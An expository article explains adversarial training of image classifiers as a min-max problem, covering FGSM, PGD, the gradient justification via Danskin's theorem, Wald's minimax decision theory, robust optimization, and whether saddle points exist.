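# Adversarial training as a min-max problem, and the use of Danskin's theorem to justify it

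## Adversarial training in brief

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each input slightly, within a fixed limit, to raise the classifier's error on it. The classifier then learns from the altered inputs instead of the originals. The first versions date from 2013 and 2014, in research on image recognition. The usual form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which describes training as a minimization problem that contains a maximization problem. The maximization finds the alterations within the limit that make the loss largest, and the minimization finds the parameters that keep this largest loss small.

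### The classifier and its ordinary training

A classifier takes an input x, for instance an image written as a list of d pixel values, and returns a probability for each of k possible labels. Which probabilities it returns depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. Write p_θ(y | x) for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. The cross-entropy loss on that example is

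L(θ, x, y) = −log p_θ(y | x).

The loss is close to 0 when the correct label has nearly all the probability, about 0.69 when it has probability 1/2, and about 4.6 when it has probability 1/100. Researchers prefer this loss to a count of errors because the count stays flat under small changes in θ and then jumps, so it can't be used to work out which way to move the parameters.

Ordinary training looks for the θ with the smallest average loss over the N training examples,

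(1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

This is empirical risk minimization. The hope behind it is that a low average on the training examples carries over to new examples from the same source. The standard algorithm is stochastic gradient descent. At each step it draws a small random batch of B examples, computes the gradient ∇_θ L on each one (the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes), averages these gradients, and moves θ a short way in the opposite direction:

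θ ← θ − η · (1/B) Σᵢ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

The learning rate is η. Nothing here refers to deliberately altered inputs. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) argue that, for this reason, it should be no surprise when a classifier with a low average loss fails on such inputs.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

An adversarial example is an input changed within a stated limit so that the model errs or its loss rises. The change can be very small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values of a photograph by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the image network GoogLeNet labeled it differently.

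Goodfellow and his co-authors start their explanation with a linear model, which scores an input x by the weighted sum wᵀx. If the n weights have average magnitude m, an adversary can raise the score by εmn by moving every coordinate of x by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each coordinate changes by only ε, but the total effect grows with the number of coordinates, and an image has many thousands. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. They conjectured that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen to them.

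The stated limit takes the form of a perturbation set S, which contains every change δ that the adversary may add to x. The standard choice is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε:

S = {δ : no coordinate of δ is larger than ε in absolute value}.

Despite the name, this is a box centred on zero with sides of length 2ε. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The radius cannot grow much further on MNIST, because an adversary who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the label. Other sets are possible, such as a limit on the Euclidean length of δ, or small rotations of the image. The choice is a judgement about what a person would regard as the same picture.

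For a fixed example (x, y), let g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y) be the loss after the perturbation. In the inner maximization, the adversary must find the δ in S that makes g(θ, δ) largest. This largest value is the worst-case loss φ(θ).

### FGSM and PGD

For a deep network, g is a complicated function of δ. Finding its exact maximum over the box is usually infeasible, so common methods try to approximate it.

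The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow and his co-authors. It replaces the loss near x with its linear approximation, L(θ, x, y) + δᵀ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). A linear function over a box is easy to maximize, because each coordinate of δ contributes separately and should go to whichever end of its range increases the sum. The answer is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where the sign function turns each coordinate of the gradient into +1 or −1 (or 0, if that coordinate is zero). One gradient computation is enough.

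For logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, FGSM solves the inner maximization exactly. The labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(wᵀx + b))). The loss depends on x only through a linear score, so the worst perturbation is δ = −εy · sign(w), and the worst-case loss has a closed form:

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(wᵀx + b))),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

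In a deep network the linear approximation can go wrong well before δ reaches the edge of the box. Projected gradient descent, PGD, therefore takes many short steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

δₜ₊₁ = Π_S(δₜ + α · sign(∇_δ g(θ, δₜ))).

Here α is the step size and Π_S is projection, which moves a point outside S to the nearest point of S. For the ℓ∞ ball, projection clips each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. The starting point δ₀ is usually a random point in this ball. The method is called gradient descent because ascent on the loss is descent on its negative. FGSM is a single PGD step from δ₀ = 0 with α = ε.

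Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. Both totals are more than ε but less than the width of the box, so a run that starts near one face cannot reach the opposite one. Step counts still vary. *SORA* (2026), a study of faster adversarial training, uses 2 steps of 4/255 in some runs and 10 steps of 2/255 in others.

PGD's extra steps make it a much stronger attack than FGSM. In experiments by Mądry et al. on CIFAR-10, a wide network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. When they trained the same architecture on FGSM examples, it reached 95.1% accuracy against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD, so it had learned to resist only the one-step attack. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the maximum either, so g(θ, δ) at the δ it returns is only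 a lower bound on φ(θ).

### The training loop

Adversarial training puts PGD inside stochastic gradient descent. One pass through the loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of B examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) from the training set.
2. For each example, run PGD with the current parameters θ to get a perturbation δᵢ.
3. Hold the perturbed inputs xᵢ + δᵢ fixed, as if they were ordinary data.
4. Compute the parameter gradient ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) on each one and average over the batch.
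5. Update the parameters: θ ← θ − η · (the average gradient).

The next pass computes fresh perturbations, because θ has changed and the old ones may no longer be the worst. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, implements the loop on MNIST with ε = 0.1. After ordinary training, a small network had a test error of 1.1% on clean images and about 71% under a 20-step PGD attack. After ten rounds of adversarial training, the error under the same attack was 2.8%, and longer or randomized PGD runs barely raised it. The method requires extra computation because every PGD step needs its own gradient. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a project that used 128 graphics processors to run the method on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

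Step 3 hides an omission. The perturbation came out of a computation that used θ, so a different θ would have produced a different δ. Suppose for the moment that there is a single worst perturbation δ*(θ) and that it varies smoothly with θ. The chain rule then gives the full rate of change of the loss as

∇_θ g(θ, δ*(θ)) + (dδ*(θ)/dθ)ᵀ ∇_δ g(θ, δ*(θ)).

The loop computes the first term and drops the second, which accounts for how the perturbation changes when the parameters change. The tutorial's code drops the second term with one command, which detaches the perturbation returned by the attack function from the record that the software uses to compute derivatives.

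Goodfellow and his co-authors had already noticed this in 2014. The derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so training on FGSM examples gives the model no information about how the adversary will respond. They also tried smoother perturbations, which let the derivative pass through, but these helped less, perhaps because they were easier to resist. Zhang and colleagues put the second term back in a fast variant of the method. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy under a strong PGD attack rose to 48.8%, from 45.5% for a standard one-step method. However, they also changed the adversary's objective, so the gain can't be attributed to the missing term alone. Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, instead estimate the term by changing one parameter at a time and measuring how far the adversary's solution moves.

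The omission does no harm in the logistic example. With δ held at −εy · sign(w), the gradient of the loss in w is a positive number times (ε · sign(w) − yx). Differentiating the closed form of the worst-case loss gives the same vector. This holds as long as no weight is zero. At a zero weight, ‖w‖₁ has a kink, and the worst-case loss may have no gradient.

For networks in general, the step in the loop may not lower the worst-case loss. A short enough step does lower the loss on the perturbed input used to compute it, provided the loss is differentiable there and the gradient is not zero. But the adversary can then choose again, and a perturbation that was harmless before the step may now cause a higher loss than the old one did before it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the step needs a justification and cited Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about the derivatives of a maximum.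 Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, replied that a step based on the gradient at an optimal adversarial example may increase the worst-case loss.

### Directional derivatives and descent directions

To settle that disagreement one needs a notion of slope that still works where a function has no gradient. The directional derivative of a function f at θ, in the direction h, is

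f′(θ; h) = limit of [f(θ + th) − f(θ)] / t as t shrinks to 0 through positive values.

The directional derivative f′(θ; h) is the rate at which f changes as one moves from θ in the direction h. The limit is one-sided, as Cevher (2023) stresses in lecture slides on this problem, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, so only the values of f from θ onward along h matter. Boyd, in lecture slides at Stanford University, defines a descent direction as an h for which f′(θ; h) is negative. Every sufficiently short step along such a direction makes f smaller, but a long step may overshoot.

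Where f is differentiable, the gradient determines the directional derivative in every direction h through f′(θ; h) = hᵀ∇f(θ). Reversing h therefore flips the sign of the derivative. Taking h = −∇f(θ) gives −‖∇f(θ)‖², which is negative unless the gradient is zero, so a small enough step of ordinary gradient descent decreases f.

A kink breaks the rule. Take the one-variable function f(θ) = max(−θ, 2θ), whose graph falls with slope −1 to the left of zero and rises with slope 2 to the right. At θ = 1 the gradient is 2. A move to the right raises f at rate 2, a move to the left lowers it at rate 2, and so left is a descent direction. At θ = 0 there is no gradient, but both directional derivatives exist:

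f′(0; +1) = 2 and f′(0; −1) = 1.

Both are positive, so neither direction is a descent direction, as expected at the minimum of f. Someone who measured the slope just to the right of zero, found 2, and flipped the sign would expect a move to the left to lower f at rate 2, but that move raises f at rate 1.

A kink need not be a minimum. The function max(θ, 3θ) also has a kink at zero, with slope 1 on the left and slope 3 on the right. Moving left from zero lowers the function, but at rate 1 rather than 3.

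Each of these functions is the larger of two straight lines, with a kink where the lines cross. The worst-case loss φ is also a maximum, taken over one function g(θ, δ) for every δ in the box, so it can have kinks even where each of those functions is smooth. The loop moves θ in the direction h = −∇_θ g(θ, δ), where δ is the perturbation that PGD returned. This h is a descent direction for the worst-case loss on that example exactly when φ′(θ; h) < 0.

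## From Wald's minimax risk to the robust loss

Mądry and colleagues placed their min-max problem in robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics that looks for decisions that still work when the data behind them are wrong. They traced the problem's history to the statistician Abraham Wald (1902–1950). Both his problem and theirs minimize a worst case, but Wald takes the maximum of an average, while Mądry and colleagues take the average of many maxima.

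### Wald's decision problem

In the 1930s, statistics had two main problems, testing hypotheses and estimating unknown quantities. As Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, recounts, a paper that Wald published in 1939 gave them a common treatment. Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, repeated the scheme in more general form. A statistician observes data X drawn from a probability distribution s, the state. The statistician doesn't know s, only that it belongs to some class of distributions. A decision rule d fixes in advance which decision to take for each possible X. A loss W(s, a) gives the cost of decision a when the true state is s, and it is zero when the decision is right. Wald left the choice of loss to the user and remarked that in industry it could often be a sum of money. The risk of a rule is its expected loss in a given state:

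r(s, d) = E_s[W(s, d(X))].

Since the risk depends on the state, one rule may do better in some states and another rule in others. Wald's first principle was to discard any rule that another rule beats, meaning that the other has no higher risk in any state and a lower risk in at least one. This usually leaves many rules. One way to choose among them is to average the risk over the states, with weights that express how likely each state seemed beforehand. Wald doubted that anyone could construct such weights in a meaningful way. He proposed instead to call a rule best if its largest risk is as small as possible:

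minimize over d the quantity sup over s of r(s, d),

where sup, the least upper bound, is the maximum whenever there is one. He thought this definition very reasonable but not the only possible one. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, points out that Wald still used hypothetical weights on the states as a device for proving theorems.

Suppose, for example, that a buyer must accept or reject a shipment that is either good or bad. Rejecting a good shipment costs 4, accepting a bad one costs 10, and a correct decision costs nothing. The buyer may test one item, which passes with probability 0.9 if the shipment is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Four rules are possible:

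| Rule | Risk if good | Risk if bad | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always reject | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Accept if the item passes | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Accept if the item fails | 3.6 | 7 | 7 |

In the third row, 0.4 is the 10% chance that a good shipment fails the test times the cost of 4, and 3 is the 30% chance that a bad one passes times the cost of 10. Accepting on a failed test is worse than accepting on a passed test in both states, so Wald's first principle removes it. Of the other three, accepting on a passed test has the lowest worst-case risk. A buyer who is 95% sure that the shipment is good would instead always accept, because that costs 0.50 on average and following the test costs 0.53, but the minimax criterion does not use that probability.

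The theory also allows the buyer to randomize, which can lower the largest risk further. If the buyer follows the test with probability 20/33 and otherwise rejects the shipment, the risk is about 1.82 in both states. Wald had shown that, for certain families of distributions and losses, the best rule has the same risk in every state. He considered this useful in practice because the statistician then knows the exact risk without knowing the state.

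Wald returned to the criterion in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945). By then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published their book on game theory, and Wald came to treat the decision problem as a two-person zero-sum game. The statistician chooses d to minimize the risk, and an imaginary opponent called Nature chooses s to maximize it. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) used results about such games to show that minimax rules exist under fairly weak conditions. Wald published a book with the same title in 1950.

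### Robust optimization and uncertainty sets

Minimizing a maximum is much older than Wald. In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich traces the idea to the eighteenth century, when Johann Heinrich Lambert wanted to make the largest error in a land survey as small as possible and admitted that he had no general method. Sniedovich argues that a min-max model is of Wald's type only if the inner maximum is taken over something that the decision maker doesn't know and to which the model assigns no probabilities. Finding the smallest circle around a set of known points is a min-max problem but not one of Wald's type, because nothing in it is uncertain. Adversarial training meets Sniedovich's condition, since the trainer doesn't know which perturbation will arrive and S doesn't specify which ones are likely.

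Robust optimization applies the same principle to problems with constraints. The modeller specifies an uncertainty set, which contains every value the data might take, and requires the constraints to hold for all of them. Allen Soyster studied linear programs of this kind in 1973. In the late 1990s Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, and separately Laurent El Ghaoui and his co-authors, showed how to solve robust problems with less conservative sets, such as ellipsoids.

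A production plan shows how this works. A factory makes x₁ units of one product and x₂ of another, which need 2 and 3 hours of machine time per unit, and it has 12 hours:

2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 12.

The plan x = (3, 2) uses exactly 12 hours. If each of the two times may be wrong by up to half an hour, the same plan may need 14.5 hours. The robust version requires the inequality to hold for every pair of times in that range. This is an infinite list of constraints, but one of them implies all the others:

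2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.5(|x₁| + |x₂|) ≤ 12.

In general, if the coefficients form a vector a and each one may be off by up to ε, the constraint aᵀx ≤ b becomes aᵀx + ε‖x‖₁ ≤ b. The uncertainty set is a box, like the ℓ∞ ball in adversarial training. The worst-case loss of a linear classifier contains the same term, with the classifier's weights in place of x.

Uncertainty can affect the cost as well as the constraints, and Sniedovich shows that the two cases are interchangeable. To minimize the largest value of a cost c(x, s) over all s, one can add a variable t and minimize it subject to c(x, s) ≤ t for every s. In *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) rewrote adversarial training this way, with t as an upper bound on the total worst-case loss. They then derived an algorithm that updates parameters and perturbations together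 instead of solving the inner maximization afresh at each step. Their convergence proof requires a loss that is convex in the parameters and strictly concave in the perturbation, and they acknowledge that deep networks do not satisfy this.

### Robust learning before deep networks

In a learning problem, the uncertain data are the training examples. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) summarizes several results of this kind. The best known are by Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor, who studied linear regression and support vector machines, a type of linear classifier.

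For regression, put the inputs in a matrix A with one row per example and one column per feature, the targets in a vector b, and the weights in w. Let an adversary change each column of A by a vector of Euclidean length at most c. The worst-case error is then

max over ΔA of ‖(A + ΔA)w − b‖₂ = ‖Aw − b‖₂ + c‖w‖₁.

If the residual Aw − b is not zero, the most damaging change moves every column a distance c along the residual, forwards if the feature's weight is positive and backwards if it is negative. Column j then adds c|wⱼ| to the length of the residual, and all the columns together add c‖w‖₁. Statisticians already used this penalty in the lasso because it sets many weights to exactly zero. The formula above, whose error term is not squared, is the square-root lasso. Xu and his co-authors concluded that the sparse solutions are a consequence of robustness. They also showed that a support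 vector machine with a penalty on the norm of its weights solves a robust problem that has no penalty.

### Two papers from 2015

In November 2015 two groups independently proposed the min-max problem as a way to train neural networks. In the notation of the previous section, both minimized

Σᵢ max over δᵢ in Sᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

over the parameters θ.

Shaham and colleagues started from robust optimization, treating the neighbourhood of each training example as an uncertainty set. They judged the exact inner maximum intractable and replaced it with a single ascent step on the linearized loss, followed by a single descent step in θ. They expected this to double the training time. With an ℓ∞ ball as the uncertainty set, the ascent step is FGSM, so existing adversarial training became a special case of their method. On MNIST, they collected 1,203 adversarial images that an ordinarily trained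 network misclassified. Networks trained with the new method labeled 34% of them correctly with an ℓ1 ball as the uncertainty set, 77% with an ℓ2 ball and 80% with an ℓ∞ ball. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly with all three. These figures overstate robustness because the attack targeted the original network, not the retrained ones. The researchers therefore also attacked each network with FGSM images made from its own gradients, and the retrained networks were still more accurate than the original.

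Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, objected that earlier training methods were heuristics with no analysis showing that they produced robust classifiers. They also asked how to differentiate the inner maximum with respect to the parameters, as stochastic gradient descent requires, and gave a short proposition in answer: if the worst-case loss is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its rate of change has a fixed bound, then for almost every θ its gradient equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at a worst-case perturbation. The proof uses Rademacher's theorem, by which a Lipschitz function has a gradient everywhere except on a set of zero volume. This is close to the justification that Mądry and colleagues later took from Danskin. However, the argument has a gap, because the proposition assumes that the loss is differentiable almost everywhere, but the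 proof uses differentiability at the worst-case perturbation, which might lie exactly on a kink.

Huang and colleagues also used one-step perturbations in their experiments, with limited Euclidean length. On MNIST, with perturbations of length 1.5, a small convolutional network trained with Goodfellow and colleagues' method had 90.4% accuracy under the strongest of three attacks, and one trained with the new method had 96.3%. The difference was smaller for a network with two hidden layers, 83.6% against 86.2%. Part of the gain may come from the tests limiting perturbations by Euclidean length, as the new method did in training.

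Mądry and colleagues cite both papers and list three differences. First, both groups had regarded the inner maximization as hard, whereas Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from many random starting points ended at similar loss values, which they took as a sign that the solutions were good enough. Second, both groups had used one-step adversaries rather than PGD. Third, Shaham and colleagues had tested only against FGSM. Mądry and colleagues pointed to a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7, which can't reflect real robustness because an adversary can turn every image uniformly grey once ε reaches 0.5. All three papers have the same objective and differ in how well their experiments solved the inner problem and tested the result.

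### The maximum inside the average

Mądry and colleagues write the objective for the whole source of data and not just for the training set. If D is the distribution from which examples come, the robust loss is

ρ(θ) = E_{(x,y)∼D}[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

and training looks for the θ that minimizes it. In practice the average runs over N training examples, which gives (1/N) Σᵢ φᵢ(θ), where φᵢ is the worst-case loss on example i. They call this a saddle point problem, although the name does not settle whether a saddle point exists.

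Wald's criterion has the form min sup E, with the average innermost. Mądry's has the form min E max. The order matters, as a case with two images shows. Suppose an adversary can apply one of two perturbations, and the losses are as follows:

| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 3 | 1 |
| Image B | 1 | 3 |

If the adversary has to apply the same perturbation to both images, the average loss is 2 whichever one it picks. If it may choose separately for each image, it applies perturbation 1 to A and perturbation 2 to B, and the average loss is 3. In general,

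max over δ of E[L(θ, x + δ, y)] ≤ E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

because an adversary that chooses for each example can always make the same choice every time. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a single perturbation δ as Wald's unknown state. That gives the left side of the inequality, which is a weaker requirement on the classifier.

### Nature chooses a distribution

The two forms agree if Nature chooses an entire distribution of perturbed examples. With the two images, Nature then has four pure options, one for each pair of perturbations to A and B. Their average losses are 2, 3, 1 and 2. The largest is 3, which equals the average of the two separate maxima.

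For the general statement one needs a way to say that no example has moved further than ε. The ∞-Wasserstein distance does this. Think of a distribution P as a heap of sand and of Q as another heap of the same total weight. Each plan for turning P into Q moves some grain furthest, and W∞(P, Q) is the smallest value that this furthest move can have. Distances between inputs use the same norm as the perturbation set, and a change of label counts as an infinite distance, so labels stay as they are. When S is the ball of radius ε,

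sup over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[L(θ, x, y)] = E_P[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

Let Q be any distribution within distance ε of P. Every point of Q comes from an example of P at most ε away, so its loss is no greater than the worst-case loss of that example. Averaging shows that the left side cannot exceed the right, even if Q splits one example's weight among several points, because an average of losses never exceeds the largest of them. For the other direction, moving every example of P to its own worst-case point gives a distribution within distance ε of P whose average loss equals the right side. This argument is enough when there are finitely many examples and the loss is continuous. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) states that the equivalence holds under mild conditions and cites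 a general proof.

Adversarial training then has Wald's form. The state is the distribution Q, and the decision rule is the classifier with parameters θ, since it turns an observation into a decision. The risk is r(Q, θ) = E_Q[L(θ, x, y)], and training minimizes the largest risk over all Q within distance ε of P.

Wald's class of states is fixed before the statistician sees any data, whereas in practice the class used in adversarial training depends on the training set. There, P puts weight 1/N on each of the N training examples, so the permitted distributions contain only points within ε of some training image. Most new images from the same source will lie more than ε from every training image. A low worst-case loss on the training set therefore does not by itself limit the loss on new images, even unperturbed ones.

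Other distances give Nature other powers. The p-Wasserstein distance limits the average of the p-th power of the distance moved, so Nature can move some examples a long way if it leaves others almost in place. Stefansson and colleagues worked out what this means for linear regression with squared error. Each example gets its own budget tᵢ, and the worst-case loss is the largest value of

(1/N) Σᵢ (|wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖∗)²

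over all budgets whose p-th powers average at most εᵖ. The dual norm ‖w‖∗ is the largest value of wᵀδ over all δ of norm at most 1. As p goes to infinity, every budget becomes ε and the formula describes adversarial training. At p = 2 it gives the square-root lasso if the inputs are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Below p = 2 the worst-case loss is infinite, because squared error grows faster than the cost of moving an example.

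Take two examples with errors 1 and 3, and let ε = 1 and ‖w‖∗ = 1. In adversarial training, the adversary raises the errors to 2 and 4, for an average squared error of 10. With p = 2, Nature does best by giving the first example a budget of 0.45 and the second 1.34, which raises the average to about 10.5. Adversarial training and the regression result of Xu and his co-authors thus correspond to two members of one family, which differ in how Nature may share its budget among the examples.

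### The worst case for a linear classifier

Logistic regression is the exception mentioned earlier, a model whose inner maximum has a formula. The adversary lowers the margin y wᵀx by as much as the box allows, which is ε‖w‖₁, as in the factory constraint. With no constant term, the worst-case loss is

φ(w) = log(1 + exp(−y wᵀx + ε‖w‖₁)).

For w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = 1 and ε = 0.1, the clean margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the clean loss is 0.201. The four corners of the box around x give margins of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. The smallest is at (0.9, 0.6), where the first coordinate has moved down and the second up. The formula gives the same value, 1.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and the loss rises to 0.263.

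A different weight vector, w = (1.5, 0), has the same clean margin of 1.5 on this example, so the ordinary training loss is the same for both. Its ℓ1 norm is only 1.5, so its worst-case margin is 1.35 and its worst-case loss is 0.231. Minimizing the worst-case loss therefore favours the vector with a zero entry, as the lasso does.

Huang and colleagues derived the formula for a general norm, with the dual norm ‖w‖∗ in place of ‖w‖₁. If the perturbation's Euclidean length is at most 0.1, the dual norm of w = (2, −1) is its Euclidean length, about 2.24, and the worst-case loss is 0.246. If the perturbation's ℓ1 norm is at most 0.1, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, 2, and the worst-case loss is 0.241.

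Because the norm is inside the logarithm, it behaves differently from the lasso penalty, which is added to the loss. Huang and colleagues considered a single example with x = 1, y = 1 and ε = 0.5. At w = 2 the adversary adds 0.19 to the loss. At w = 10 it adds only 0.007, because the example is then so far on the correct side that a shift of 0.5 barely changes the loss. A lasso penalty of 0.5|w| would grow from 1 to 5. The added term is therefore not convex in w, although Huang and colleagues proved that the whole worst-case loss is.

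They also proved that, on data a linear classifier can separate perfectly, logistic regression with an adversary has a best w if the widest gap the classifier can leave between the two classes is narrower than 2ε. In that case, whichever direction w takes, at least one example has a negative worst-case margin, and scaling w up makes the loss on that example grow without limit. Ordinary logistic regression has no best w on such data, because scaling up a separating w always lowers the loss.

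## Whether the problem has a saddle point, and what a solution would guarantee

Mądry and colleagues call their min-max problem a saddle point problem, but solving a min-max problem and finding a saddle point are different tasks. In the min-max problem the trainer chooses θ first, and the adversary sees the choice and answers with the worst δ in S. A saddle point is a pair (θ\*, δ\*) at which neither player gains by moving alone:

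g(θ\*, δ) ≤ g(θ\*, δ\*) ≤ g(θ, δ\*) for every θ and every δ in S.

So δ\* is a worst perturbation for θ\*, and θ\* is the best choice of parameters against an adversary who always plays δ\*. Game theorists call such a pair a pure Nash equilibrium, and *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) applies the term to a classifier and an attack.

### The minimax inequality

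Suppose that the adversary had to commit to δ first and the trainer could then fit θ to it. The trainer would do at least as well as before:

max over δ of min over θ of g(θ, δ) ≤ min over θ of max over δ of g(θ, δ).

The proof uses the fact that, for any θ′ and δ′, min over θ of g(θ, δ′) ≤ g(θ′, δ′) ≤ max over δ of g(θ′, δ). The left side depends only on δ′ and the right side only on θ′, so the maximum of the left side over δ′ is at most the minimum of the right side over θ′.

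At a saddle point, g(θ\*, δ\*) is both the maximum of g(θ\*, δ) over δ and the minimum of g(θ, δ\*) over θ. The min-max is therefore at most g(θ\*, δ\*), and the max-min is at least g(θ\*, δ\*). Since the max-min never exceeds the min-max, the two are equal, so a gap between them rules out a saddle point. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) derives the same equality.

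Von Neumann proved in 1928 that there is no gap between the min-max and max-min values in games where each player has finitely many moves and may choose among them at random. Maurice Sion proved a more general theorem in 1958. It applies when each player's set of choices is convex, at least one of the two sets is compact (closed and bounded, for lists of numbers), and the payoff is continuous, convex in θ and concave in δ. The theorem still holds if the payoff is only quasi-concave in δ, which means that for every number c the δ with g(θ, δ) ≥ c form a convex set, and quasi-convex in θ, which means that the θ with g(θ, δ) ≤ c form a convex set. If both sets of choices are compact, a saddle point exists.

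If the loss is not concave in δ, a saddle point may not exist. For example, let g(θ, δ) = (θ − δ)², with θ and δ both between −1 and 1. For a fixed θ, the adversary picks the endpoint farther from θ, so φ(θ) = (1 + |θ|)², which has its minimum of 1 at θ = 0. If the adversary commits first, the trainer sets θ = δ and the loss is 0. The min-max is therefore 1 and the max-min is 0, so there is no saddle point. If the players took turns, they would never settle, because the trainer would follow the adversary to 1, the adversary would jump to −1, and the trainer would follow again. The function is convex in θ, as Sion's theorem requires, but it is also convex in δ rather than concave.

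Randomizing closes the gap. An adversary who picks −1 or 1 with equal probability causes an expected loss of ½(θ − 1)² + ½(θ + 1)² = θ² + 1. The trainer can't get this below 1, even if it knows those probabilities.

### Why deep networks meet neither condition

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their outer problem is not convex and their inner problem is not concave. A network with two hidden units is enough to show the first. Let the score of an input x be

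v₁ · max(0, u₁x) + v₂ · max(0, u₂x),

with u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = −1. The score then equals x. Swapping the two units gives a different parameter vector with the same score. Halfway between the two vectors every weight is zero, and so is the score. On the example x = 1 with label +1, the logistic loss is 0.313 at both ends and 0.693 in the middle, whereas a convex function is never higher in the middle than at both ends.

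The evidence that the loss is not concave in the perturbation is experimental. Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima far apart within the box, and the loss on the line between two of them was lower than at either end, which is impossible for a concave or quasi-concave function. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, reaches the same conclusion about generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks compete. Sion's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a particular network might still have a saddle point, though no general theorem guarantees one.

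### Randomized classifiers and unrestricted ones

The adversary's half of the condition can easily be made to hold. If Nature chooses a whole distribution Q of perturbed examples, as in the version of the problem that has Wald's form, the expected loss is linear in Q and therefore concave. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that the set of permitted distributions is convex and compact.

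The trainer's half is harder, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their losses. Meunier and colleagues let the trainer randomize too, classifying each input with a network drawn from a distribution over θ. They proved that both orders of play then have the same value for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. The theorem does not directly cover cross-entropy, which is unbounded, and ordinary adversarial training produces a single θ rather than a distribution.

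Their example shows how much error a fixed choice of classifier can add. Half of the data lie at 0 and have label −1. A quarter lie at −1 and a quarter at 1, all with label +1, and the adversary may move each point by up to 1. The trainer has two classifiers. One predicts +1 only to the right of ½, and the other only to the left of −½. Each errs on a quarter of the clean data, and the adversary can make either one err on everything. If the trainer picks between them at random with equal probability, the adversary can make only one of the two err on each point at 0, and the expected error drops to 3/4. An adversary who had to commit first could also raise the expected error to no more than 3/4. The example is artificial, since a classifier that always predicts −1 would err on only half of the data, but it shows that the order of play can change the result.

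Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, removed the parameters instead. For two-class problems, they let the trainer pick any measurable function of the input and proved that the min-max and max-min values are equal for a wide class of losses. It follows that some perturbations are the strongest possible against every optimal classifier at once. They suggest that this may explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. However, the networks of one architecture are only a small part of all measurable functions, so the result does not extend to minimization over θ.

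### Solutions that respect the order of play

*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2020) treats adversarial training as a sequential game in which the trainer picks a classifier and the adversary then picks the noise. A solution is a global minimax point, or Stackelberg equilibrium, which is a pair (θ\*, δ\*) where θ\* minimizes φ and δ\* is a worst perturbation for θ\*. Such a point exists whenever g is continuous and the sets of allowed θ and δ are compact. In the example with (θ − δ)², the pairs (0, 1) and (0, −1) are both global minimax points.

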